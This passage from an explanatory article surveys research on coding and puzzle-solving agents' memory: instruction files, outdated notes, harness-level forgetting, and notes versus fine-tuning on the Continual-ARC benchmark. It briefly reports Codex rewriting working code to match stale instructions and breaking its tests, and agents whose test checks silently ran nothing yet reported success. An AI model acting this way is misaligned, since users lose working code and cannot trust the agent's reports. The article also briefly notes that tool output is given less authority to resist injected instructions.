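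Feedback also affects whether agents improve. In the furniture series, the agent receives a score after every forecast and can keep its code and data from year to year, and all twelve systems improved with experience. In the disease series, it receives no score, and seven of the twelve did worse with experience. One agent had already seen data from earlier studies that could have helped with 28 patient groups missing from the current study, but it decided those groups didn't apply and gave them all the same estimate.

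But an agent may not be able to tell from a score what went wrong. After one furniture forecast, which covered 75 combinations of product, store and year, an agent decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It made the next forecast nearly flat, at about 228 a year. A year later it decided this had been too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580. Its overall score had barely changed, from 0.945 to 0.936. The corrections in the bank experiment were much more informative because they contained the right actions.

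Continual Learning Bench gives its database columns obscure names so that the agent has something to discover, but in coding, much of the useful knowledge is already in the repository. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 real tasks, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. Claude Code passed 55.6% of its runs with the file and 53.3% without it, while Codex passed 56.9% with it and 58.8% without. Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents had usually lacked skill, not information. One agent, for example, had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. However, the experiment was so small that it would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

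One project's AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which the agent could otherwise learn only by running it and waiting. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. It didn't solve more tasks, so the success rate alone would not have shown the benefit.

Knowledge from one coding task may also help little with the next. In *SWE-Bench-CL*, Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025) arranged 273 software issues in sequence to test agents with and without memory. Problems with the test software made the results inconclusive, but the researchers also compared the correct solutions and found little overlap. An agent may need more general lessons than how it fixed the last bug, such as where to look or how to run the tests.

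It is harder to predict whether a stronger model will gain more from memory. A strong model has less room to improve, but it may write better notes and use them better. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 14.9 points in the bank tasks and Mistral Large gained 10.6, although Mistral's rate grew by a larger factor. In Continual Learning Bench, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 gained less from its full history than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. A task that is too easy or too hard for a model can't show any effect of memory, and Khatri found that 6 of 15 shared tasks were in the middle range of difficulty for only one of the two agents.

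Weaker models may benefit most when they don't have to manage the notes themselves. In SCLATE, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the least of the ten models from Claude Code's auto memory, 5.8 points over no memory. With the addition of Mem0, which extracts facts without the agent having to decide to write them down, its gain was 29.5 points, the largest of the ten.

Training can also improve note-taking. Jung and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the first 20 simulated workdays, in some cases together with its memory system. In Hermes with the memory product Hindsight, the share of stored facts that mentioned one of the benchmark's procedural rules rose from 23.6% to 40.6%. On the remaining ten days, the model's accuracy rose by 7.6 to 11.8 points in five of six configurations. Two of those five had no added memory product, so better notes can't explain all the improvement.

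## What goes wrong as notes accumulate?

Fixed weights prevent catastrophic forgetting in the model, but the agent can still lose abilities when its notes change. One file often serves many kinds of task, so text the agent adds for today's job also goes into the model's input for older kinds of job, and the agent may then fail at something it used to do correctly. *Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this harness-level forgetting and proposes testing every change to the harness before it takes effect.

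### Testing a change before accepting it

In their system, a model proposes a change, and an evaluator compares the changed harness with the current one. It accepts the change only if all three of these conditions hold:

Δ ≥ δ, D ≤ B and v = 1

Δ is the improvement on test cases from the current task, and δ is the smallest improvement worth having. D is the number of earlier successes that the change breaks in a sample of old tasks, and B is the largest number allowed. v is 1 if the changed harness still works properly, for example if its output has the right format. When several changes pass, the evaluator picks the one that does best on the current task.

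Suppose a coding agent solves 6 of 10 test cases in its current project, and δ is 1. A model proposes four edits to the agent's notes:

| Edit | Current cases solved | Earlier successes broken | Valid | Accepted if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a section for the new project | 7 | 0 | Yes | B is 0 or more |
| Shorten the old notes to make room | 8 | 1 | Yes | B is 1 or more |
| Replace the old notes | 9 | 4 | Yes | B is 4 or more |
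| Add a command that the harness can't run | 9 | 0 | No | Never |

The evaluator takes the first edit with B = 0, the second with B = 1, and the third with no limit. A strict limit protects old abilities but gives up some improvement on new work, which researchers call the trade-off between stability and plasticity. The limit applies to each change separately, so with B = 1, ten accepted changes could break ten earlier successes.

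Kang and colleagues tested the two extreme settings on AlfWorld, the simulated household tasks, with a small frozen model, Qwen3.5-9B. The agent practised six kinds of task in sequence. They measured forgetting as the drop from the best score to the final score on each earlier kind of task, averaged across those kinds.

| Harness | Final success rate | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 47.1% | None |
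| Updated, any loss allowed | 63.0% | 10.9% |
| Updated, no loss allowed | 61.7% | 2.6% |

The version without a limit scored higher overall only because of the last kind of task, which it had no time to forget. On the five earlier kinds it averaged 55.6%, compared with 58.8% for the strict version. In this test, a language model judged from past records whether each of the strict version's changes was acceptable, because rerunning old tasks could have altered the simulated environment.

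The researchers did rerun old questions in a series of four reasoning tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Losses allowed per change (B) | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.3% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 63.5% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| No limit | 60.1% | 3.5% |

Allowing one loss gave the best accuracy. Some forgetting occurred even when no losses were allowed (B = 0), because the system checks only a sample of old questions. The best setting also varies by model. With a newer DeepSeek model on the same four tasks, the version with no limit on losses beat the strict one by more than five points.

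The main drawback is the amount of computation required. By the fourth task, the evaluator had to run each proposed change on 80 current questions and 240 old ones. This is practical for short questions, but if each of the 320 were a ten-minute software repair, testing one edit would take 53 hours of agent time.

### Lessons that displace each other

How much an agent forgets depends on how widely each lesson applies. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of updating a harness around Gemini 3.6 Flash. GEPA rewrites a section of the system prompt that the model receives on every task. ReasoningBank stores a note after each task and, for each new task, loads the note from the task with the most similar request. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the code that controls the agent. The agent worked through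 tasks in blocks of 50, with one kind of task per block. The table gives averages over four series of these blocks, in percentage points.

| Method | Gain right after practice | Loss while practising other tasks | Net gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

All three methods left the agent better than it started, but the method that learned the most also had the largest losses. Losses were worst when two kinds of task looked alike but called for opposite behaviour. In one block of tasks, users left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In the next, users supplied everything and the agent lost credit for asking unnecessary questions. GEPA's prompt raised accuracy on the incomplete requests by 15.5 points after the first block. During the second, GEPA rewrote the prompt to favour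 immediate action, and only 2.5 points of that gain remained.

ReasoningBank deleted no notes, but its gain on the incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. The two kinds of request used nearly the same words, so in 52% of cases the search returned a note from the wrong kind of request. A stricter similarity threshold would not help, because requests of different kinds were as similar to each other as requests of the same kind.

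"Ask if a necessary detail is missing, and otherwise act" combines the two lessons and would work in both blocks, just as a parameter handled the changing direction in the ARC-AGI-3 game. The agent needed to record the condition along with the behaviour, but nothing in the first block required it to.

### Notes that go out of date

A note can also become wrong when the project changes. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that an automatic check of instruction files in 356 repositories found outdated references to code in 23.0% of them.

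Agents tend to follow outdated instruction files even when they can see that the code no longer matches them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project, and 90.1% of their choices matched the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also changed working code to fit the outdated instructions, and after 17 of those runs the project's original tests no longer passed.

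Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The harness delivers CLAUDE.md as an instruction and code as the result of a tool call. Developers train models to give tool results less authority, so that a hostile sentence in a file can't take over the agent. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving existing code priority over documentation and asking the agent to report any conflict. This raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. However, in every test project, CLAUDE.md was the outdated source. In a team that has just adopted a new convention and not yet converted its code, the same sentence would be an instruction to keep using the old one.

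Outdated lines from real projects can do damage that is harder to notice. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found three such lines in active projects and had agents fix bugs with each line unchanged, corrected or deleted. One project's AGENTS.md gave the test command `pytest tests/ifds`, although the tests had moved to another folder. The command found no tests, but the agents often passed its output through a second command that reported success. As a result, Sonnet 5.5's first check of its repair tested nothing in 19 of 40 runs with the outdated line.

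The agents still fixed the bugs in nearly every run. Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls, or a third more, with the outdated command than with the corrected one. The researchers detected no extra work from the other two lines. Deleting the test command didn't reduce Sonnet's work, because it then had to figure out how to run the tests. No agent repaired the file, so each later session that used the command would repeat the extra work. Correcting the line worked best, but someone has to notice the error first, and they can't tell from the success rate that it's there.

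### Can outdated memory be worse than none?

The scores mentioned earlier, 0.21 with append-only memory and 0.31 with none, come from a simulation in *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). The agent had to choose the right tool for each task, and at some point the right choice changed without notice. A fixed program made the choices, not a language model, so the result shows that old notes do harm if the agent keeps following them, but not how often a real model would do so.

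TEPA avoids the problem by revoking notes. It stores each note under a key, such as "tool for reading this type of file". Once enough evidence contradicts a note, TEPA moves it to an archive that ordinary searches don't cover. With TEPA, the simulated agent succeeded in 95.0% of tasks after the change. In a separate test, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered 58.3% of questions about changed facts with append-only memory and 89.0% with TEPA, but keeping only the latest value for each key did as well as TEPA. The test didn't measure the model's performance without memory. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored only 4.0%.

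The difficult part in practice is recognizing that two notes are about the same thing. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. In one condition, every statement used the person's or organization's full name, and in the other, later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. The table shows how often a search returned the current fact first in each condition.

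| Method | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46.4% | 11.1% |
| Keep everything, put the newest of the top results first | 92.5% | 73.7% |
| Overwrite when the name matches exactly | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Overwrite when the name matches approximately | 96.8% | 71.4% |

With full names, plain similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Sorting by date takes little compute and fixes most of this, but the old version usually stays among the results, and one of the two models that read the sorted results did worse than with unsorted ones. Overwriting removes the old version if the system recognizes that both notes describe the same fact, but it destroys a good note if the system wrongly matches two different facts. A coding agent has the same difficulty telling whether a note about "the build step" and another about "compiling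 dist/" describe the same thing.

Marking a note as outdated, as databases do, means a mistake can be undone. But *MoM* (2026) points out that agents extract the keys from ordinary language, that the model updating the notes makes errors, and that the model reading them has room for only part of the record.

Leaving an outdated note in the context alongside its replacement can mislead a model even when the prompt indicates which is newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four numbered statements, with the instruction that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when one statement contained the answer and the other three were unrelated. Replacing one of the unrelated statements with an outdated version of the answer lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B.

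Many of the outdated answers were true in the real world, while the newer ones were invented. For example, one newer answer named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which Beaumarchais wrote. The models' weights therefore probably favoured the old answers too. They could similarly favour common practice over a note that contradicts it, such as one that gives an unusual test command.

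### Damage from repeated rewriting

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that constantly tidying notes to prevent these problems often helps at first and then does harm. They gave a coding agent full control of its notes while it worked through a long series of grid puzzles, and tested it along the way on puzzles it hadn't seen.

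| Model | No memory | Best score | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still ended with a higher score than it had without memory. The table also overstates the decline somewhat, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. An experiment run ten times on 33 puzzles gives firmer evidence. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updating its notes and 38.5% after ten rounds, even though it had the correct solutions while writing the notes.

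Zhang and colleagues then changed what the model could do when it updated its notes after each puzzle:

| What happens after each puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| It only adds notes, and can see the old ones | 50.0% |
| It adds and deletes notes, but can't edit them | 64.0% |
| It only adds notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| The harness keeps the original records and no notes | 76.6% |

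Each rewrite of the notes can lose details, and the next rewrite starts from the version without them. The models also combined lessons from different kinds of puzzles and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Deleting whole notes did less damage than editing them.

This is consistent with the successful consolidation of the Pokémon notes, where Claude compared the notes with the original session records. The timing of updates also matters. On 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, its accuracy stayed at 100% with notes written in one pass over all the solutions, but fell to 52.6% by the tenth round with notes updated after every puzzle. The evidence favours keeping the original records and consolidating occasionally. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) similarly found in *Continual-ARC* that agents' own notes saved less effort than a simple store of each task's examples.

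But original records take up far more space than notes. A harness that keeps them all must either load a very long input or search for the relevant part, and a search can return the wrong record.

### How well do models use long inputs?

Recent models accept very long inputs but use them better for some purposes than for others. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested models on tasks that require them to keep track of their place in the text, such as sorting a long list of identifiers. Performance fell by an average of 62.8% as the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, a drop that would take a model's score from 80% to about 30%. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 fell even between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and that both made least use of facts in the middle of the input.

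The difficulty of the task matters as much as the length of the input. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on inputs of at least 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the basic versions of the tasks, but all scored much lower on harder versions. Newer models still struggle with some long documents. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate, 43.9%, on Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over long and fragmented medical records, though the cases would be hard at any length.

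Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and uses its own notes to improve its work. In the puzzle experiments by Zhang and colleagues, padding the input to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points. Both results are compatible with the failures above, because a model that can find one relevant passage in a long text may still be unable to combine many passages.

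Claude Code's memory index is unlikely to cause trouble just by being long, since the harness loads at most about 7,000 tokens of it. A few conflicting lines can do more harm than a lot of irrelevant text. When Poikarayil and colleagues increased the retrieved notes from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the notes always included the current fact. Most of its errors were on questions where the notes also included an outdated version of that fact.

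Loading fewer notes reduces this interference but makes the agent more likely to miss one it needs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that teams measure the longest input at which a model stays reliable on their own kind of work. A model may retrieve one fact from 128,000 tokens but need a much shorter input for a code change that depends on several files. Measuring this limit takes repeated runs at each length, because a single run can't separate the effect of length from chance.

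## What do learned weights provide that notes do not?

Weights affect every output, so an agent that trained on its experience wouldn't have to find the right note first. Lenton and colleagues tested how much this helps with Continual-ARC, a November 2026 benchmark that scores notes and weight updates on the same scale. Notes could match training on kinds of puzzle the agent had already met, but on new kinds, training helped considerably and notes hardly helped at all.

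### How Continual-ARC works

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, the first and easiest edition of the series that includes the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each task is a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another, for example by enlarging every cell into a block. The agent sees the task's name and an input grid, and must produce the output grid. A program generates a new input each time the task returns, so storing old answers doesn't help.

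The agent pays for feedback:

- A wrong answer costs 1 point, and the agent learns only that it was wrong.
- A demonstration, which is another worked example of the same rule, also costs 1 point. The agent can buy up to eight per puzzle.
- An unsolved puzzle costs 16 points. A puzzle ends as unsolved after eight wrong answers.

An agent that buys two demonstrations, answers wrongly once and then gets it right pays 3 points out of 16.

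The stream consists of 200 puzzles, eight for each of 25 tasks. About four tasks are active at a time, and each appears in short bursts. The median gap between bursts is 5 puzzles and the longest is 141. Every puzzle starts a new session. After the final verdict, the agent gets another turn in which it can save anything. The instructions tell it that tasks will return.

At the end of the stream, the researchers freeze the agent's notes and weights and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. The seen test has four new puzzles for each of the 25 tasks in the stream, and the unseen test has 100 tasks that were not in it. An agent that has just memorized 25 rules will improve only on the seen test, while one that has become better at working out rules should improve on both.

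### Measuring what the agent learned

As in Continual Learning Bench, the comparison is with a memory-wiped baseline. Let U be the agent's average cost as a percentage of the 16 points, and U₀ the baseline's. U* is the cost of an agent with perfect memory, which pays as much as the baseline when a task first appears and nothing when it returns. The share learned during the stream is

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

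It is 0 if memory makes no difference, 1 if memory is perfect, and negative if memory does harm. With invented numbers, a stream of five puzzles from tasks A and B might go like this:

| Puzzle | Baseline | Agent with memory | Perfect memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A, return | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B, first time | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A, return | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B, return | 16 | 8 | 0 |
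| **Total points** | **36** | **24** | **12** |
| **Share of the budget** | **45%** | **30%** | **15%** |

The agent has learned L = (45 − 30) / (45 − 15) = 0.5, or half of what perfect memory would have saved.

For the two tests, the researchers use the share saved:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

If the baseline uses 50% of the budget on a test and the agent uses 40%, S is 0.2. S is relative, so it can make a tiny reduction look large. Going from 2% of the budget to 1% gives an S of 0.5, while going from 100% to 90% gives only 0.1.

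### What the harnesses saved

Most experiments used two models, Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, in the prime-agent harness. Lenton and colleagues compared these agents with two simpler methods that don't rely on the agent to decide what to keep. An example cache stores every demonstration the agent has bought and shows it again for free. A program library prompts the model to write a Python program that carries out the task's rule, keeps the program if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it when the task returns.

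| Method | Model | L in the stream | S on seen tasks | S on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness as shipped | Qwen3.5-9B | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Harness as shipped | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Harness with guidance to save programs | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Harness with guidance to save programs | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Example cache | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
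| Example cache | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Program library | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Program library | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash's notes, with guidance to both models | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.29 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Weights trained on GLM-5.3 Flash's moves | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

In the last column, only the 0.29 is distinguishable from zero. But when the researchers ran the whole stream two more times with GLM-5.3 Flash and the harness as shipped, with many more tests, they found small savings of 0.25 on seen tasks and 0.08 on unseen ones.

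The harnesses saved so little by default because the rule for a task was usually missing from the opening input. GLM-5.3 Flash had written a rule for each of the 25 tasks, but prime-agent puts at most six notes into the input at the start of a session and chooses them before the task is known. Tasks with a stored rule came up again 154 times, and the rule was in the opening input only 40 times. In those 40 cases the agent solved every puzzle and used 10.6% of its budget, compared with 23.7% in the other 114.

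The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in prime-agent and two other harnesses, hermes-agent and openclaw, and each failed at a different point. In prime-agent, the model never saved a note to the store that later sessions read. In hermes-agent, it loaded skill files nearly every time it returned, but they contained mostly general advice. In openclaw, a note enters permanent memory only after the agent has searched for it repeatedly, and the agent never did.

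A simple request to store anything useful raised GPT-6 Luna's saving on seen tasks to 0.42 in prime-agent, but had no measurable effect in the other two harnesses. Detailed guidance worked much better, telling the agent to write a program for each task, check it against the demonstrations, store it, and run it first when the task returned. With this guidance, GPT-6 Luna's saving on seen tasks was 0.62 to 0.72 across the three harnesses at its high reasoning setting, but only 0.28 to 0.35 at its low one. The harnesses could evidently carry the knowledge from one session to the next, but the agents lacked good judgment about what to store and where.

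None of this measurably helped with unseen tasks after correction for multiple comparisons. A program for one task doesn't solve another, but its parts might help. A set of 160 basic functions is enough to build all 400 training rules in ARC-AGI-1, and programs built from them solve some of the tasks in the pool from which the unseen test tasks were drawn. The researchers therefore told GLM-5.3 Flash to keep a library of small, reusable functions. By the end of the stream the library had 75 functions, but 21 of the 25 saved programs only called one function containing the whole solution. Only one function was used in two programs. They then gave the model a ready-made library of basic functions, which it used in fewer than one in ten tasks. Neither library produced measurable savings on unseen tasks.

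Notes can help with new puzzles in a system built for that purpose. In *ArcMemo* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025), a model broke its solutions down into separate general ideas and selected the relevant ones for each new puzzle. This raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from 55.17 to 59.33, with the weights unchanged. The form of the notes matters too. *Metis* (2026) reports that on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, notes in words carried over to unseen tasks more reliably than stored code, which ran efficiently but broke when the task changed. This fits the results for GLM-5.3 Flash, whose small saving on unseen tasks came from rules in words rather than programs.

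### The same teacher, through notes and through training

The closest comparison between notes and weights uses GLM-5.3 Flash to teach Qwen3.5-9B in two ways. With notes, GLM-5.3 Flash plays through a stream of puzzles and keeps notes, and before each puzzle the student receives all the notes made so far. With weights, the student plays the stream itself. At each step, the teacher writes the reply it would have given in the student's place, including its reasoning, and fine-tuning makes the student more likely to reply that way. This method is called DAgger, and here it changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones.

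The notes saved nothing measurable until both models had the guidance about programs. Then they saved 0.34 on seen tasks but nothing measurable on unseen ones. Training saved 0.57 on seen tasks and 0.29 on unseen ones, and the share of unseen puzzles the student solved rose from about 19% to 49%. The student also showed no measurable forgetting of tasks it hadn't practised for a long time, probably because each round of training included all the earlier games.

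The comparison has several limits:

- **The harness.** Part of the gain came from learning to operate it. The untrained student often produced replies that the harness couldn't read as an action, and it solved more unseen puzzles without the harness (31%) than with it. Outside the harness it used about 74% of the budget on unseen puzzles, and the trained student used 60%. Measured that way, training saved about 0.18.
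- **The teacher.** The student imitated a stronger model, which had also read a page of advice on how to play. The benchmark doesn't charge for the 21,047 replies that the teacher supplied. When the researchers trained the student on the results of its own games instead, it stopped improving after a few early wins.
- **The models and puzzles.** Both models are relatively small, and ARC-AGI-1 is the easiest of the benchmark's three tracks. On ARC-AGI-2, Kimi K3.1 Pro with a program library saved 0.92 on seen tasks and nothing measurable on unseen ones, but the researchers haven't trained any weights on the harder tracks.

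A more capable agent might write better notes or need less help with the harness, so the gap between notes and weights could be smaller for the models in Claude Code or Codex. Training also doesn't always carry over to new problems. *MatheMagic* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to infer unfamiliar mathematical rules from examples. The model did well on the examples it had trained on but largely failed on new ones, and it could handle new rules only if they were exceptionally simple.

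### Why might training carry over further?

One explanation is that some skills are hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that people know more than they can tell, and riding a bicycle is a standard example. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that such skills depend on many quantities that vary continuously and affect one another, so no list of if-then rules, however long, can capture them. The paper's argument is conceptual and is not backed by an experiment.

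Measurements suggest that words can convey most concepts, but not all. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) examined 1,270 concepts and found that models could already convey 321 of them in words. It projects that larger models could convey another 884. The remaining 65, about 5%, include concepts that name social norms. A model can sometimes put into words knowledge that people have difficulty explaining. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a model did this after studying experts' conversations, and its explanations were more useful than the experts' own, including for teaching novices.

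Continual-ARC offers indirect evidence on this question. The researchers asked the teacher, GLM-5.3 Flash, to write its student a letter with whatever would help most on future tasks, including unseen ones. The letter could have filled the student's context window but was only 1,784 tokens long. With the letter in its input, the student did slightly worse on unseen tasks than the baseline. Perhaps the teacher's skill can't be put into words, but the teacher may also have written a poor letter, or the student may have been too weak to follow it. The page of playing advice saved the untrained student 0.09 on unseen tasks, so words could convey some of what it needed, but training saved 0.19 more than the page did.

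Another possibility is that notes are too narrow a channel. The teacher's replies added up to 21.3 million tokens, or 162 times the student's context window. No set of notes could have held them all at once. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give a formula that makes this argument precise. They measure the value of a memory in bits. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 without the memory and 1/2 with it, the cost of encoding that answer falls from 3 bits to 1, so the memory is worth 2 bits. On average, for context and for weights alike,

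value = I + K − d

I is the information the memory holds about the answer. K is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, for instance about the format of answers. Even an uninformative context can provide this benefit. The loss d arises because the model doesn't make the best use of the memory.

The information I can't exceed what the memory can store, so a full context window limits what notes can contribute. But if all the relevant experience fits into the window, training can beat context only by d, which measures how badly the model reads its context. The choice also depends on how much data there is. Chlon and Huang propose a statistical test for choosing between a trained model and one that reads the examples in context, and one of their experiments applied it to predicting air pressure on wing shapes. The test always favoured the trained model when there were 128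 example designs, but with 32 it favoured reading in context in two of three runs.

Lenton and colleagues tested part of this explanation by widening the channel to put all 71 of the teacher's saved files, about 89,000 tokens, into the student's input on every call. The saving on seen tasks rose from 0.34 to 0.64, about as much as training achieved, but the saving on unseen tasks was only 0.02. A narrow channel therefore explains why the student had trouble using notes about familiar tasks, but not why the notes failed to help with new ones. However, the files contained far less than the 21.3 million tokens of replies, so a much wider channel might still help.

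The running cost of rereading notes doesn't explain the results either, since the benchmark penalizes only wrong answers, demonstrations and unsolved puzzles. Training the student cost about $1,250, including the teacher's replies. At the prices the researchers list for cached text, rereading 89,000 tokens of notes with Qwen3.5-9B costs about $0.0016 per call, so it would take about 780,000 calls to match the cost of training. A more expensive model or longer notes would lower that number of calls, but so far cost alone isn't a strong reason to train an agent on one person's work.

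Training combines many lessons at once, which best explains the results. Every example adjusts the same weights, so patterns shared by thousands of examples can accumulate, including habits nobody has identified. Notes store lessons separately, so the model has to find and combine the relevant ones while it works. The failed library of reusable functions shows that an agent can store 25 solutions without extracting what they have in common.

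If this is right, more varied experience should help with new tasks, and it did. When the student trained on the games of two users, each with 25 different tasks, its saving on unseen tasks rose from 0.29 to 0.40. With four users it was 0.39, but rose to 0.46 when the researchers retrained the student from scratch on all the games together. However, more users also meant more training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, and the explanation remains a conjecture.

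### When context works better than training

Training can also leave a model with knowledge it can use only in narrow ways. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that required a simple inference. They invented the facts, so the model couldn't know them from earlier training.

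One set of data described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training examples for the celebrities in the test always gave the name before the description. In the test, the model was given the description and had to give the name. It answered almost every question correctly when the data was in its context, but almost none after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names that had followed a description in other training examples, whatever the question.

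The same thing could happen with a note such as "`npm run build` creates the dist/ folder". A model with that line in its context can easily answer "what creates dist/?", but a model that has only trained on the line might not be able to.

Context also did better than fine-tuning on syllogisms made of nonsense words. One task was to conclude that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Context had a smaller advantage on a larger set of 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts in this set, perhaps because related facts in other articles supported the same conclusion. Neither method did well when the only fact the model had about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

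Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two methods by having a model work out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the data in its context, and adding them to the training examples. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as putting the data in context, and often better. Much of the weakness of ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from training examples that left these inferences unstated. In DAgger, too, the student trains on a teacher's reasoning about each situation, not just on a record of what happened.

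These results are compatible with Continual-ARC because the two studies measured different things. In the celebrity test, the answer followed from facts in the context. The unseen puzzles required the agent to be better at solving puzzles in general, since there was no stored fact to look up. Model size probably matters too. With a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, context did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some questions, including syllogisms. Continual-ARC also used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, so it may understate what a larger one could do with notes. However, the Gemini study tested models from only one family, all older than today's reasoning models.

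Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that earlier comparisons of the two methods disagree because they used different amounts of data for each, fine-tuned too briefly or used measures that weren't comparable. The team taught 18 open models artificial languages, in which a fixed grammar generates strings of symbols. A model passed the test if it gave valid strings a higher probability than similar strings with errors. Fine-tuning was better than in-context learning for recognizing new strings from the training language. On other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was similar to the training language. In-context learning varied much more from model to model, and larger models were better at it.

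*Latent learning* (2025), a follow-up to the Gemini study, suggests that the two kinds of learning complement each other. What a model learns in its weights may stay tied to the task or format in which it encountered the information, but a stored record of the experience can go back into the context later and serve a purpose nobody anticipated during training. This is another reason to keep original records, besides the damage that repeated rewriting does to notes.

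### What notes do more easily

A note can take effect in the next session. An agent that learns that the tests need a database server can write that down in one sentence, and a user can check the sentence before anything depends on it. In Continual-ARC, by contrast, the student had to play 24 puzzles before training could start. The 177 rounds of training took about half an hour each on average, and 152 of them did not improve the adapter.

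A person or an agent can also correct a single false note, as happened with the one about Mt. Moon during consolidation, whereas an adapter has no individual line to edit. The researchers kept every version of their adapter, so they could restore an earlier one, but that would also discard everything the student had learned since.

Notes can also move to another model, as the bank experiment showed when two models' notes were swapped. An adapter fits only the model it was trained with. If a developer replaces that model with a newer one, the notes still work to some extent, but the developer has to train a new adapter.

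## Why are the weights not updated after each session?

Claude Code and Codex keep their models frozen and save text between sessions. A vendor could instead train the model on each user's sessions overnight and serve the new weights in the morning, and several research systems from 2026 do something close to this. Researchers have measured two of the obstacles, forgetting and the cost of training, fairly well. The concerns about privacy and safety testing rest more on argument than on measurement.

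### What stands in the way

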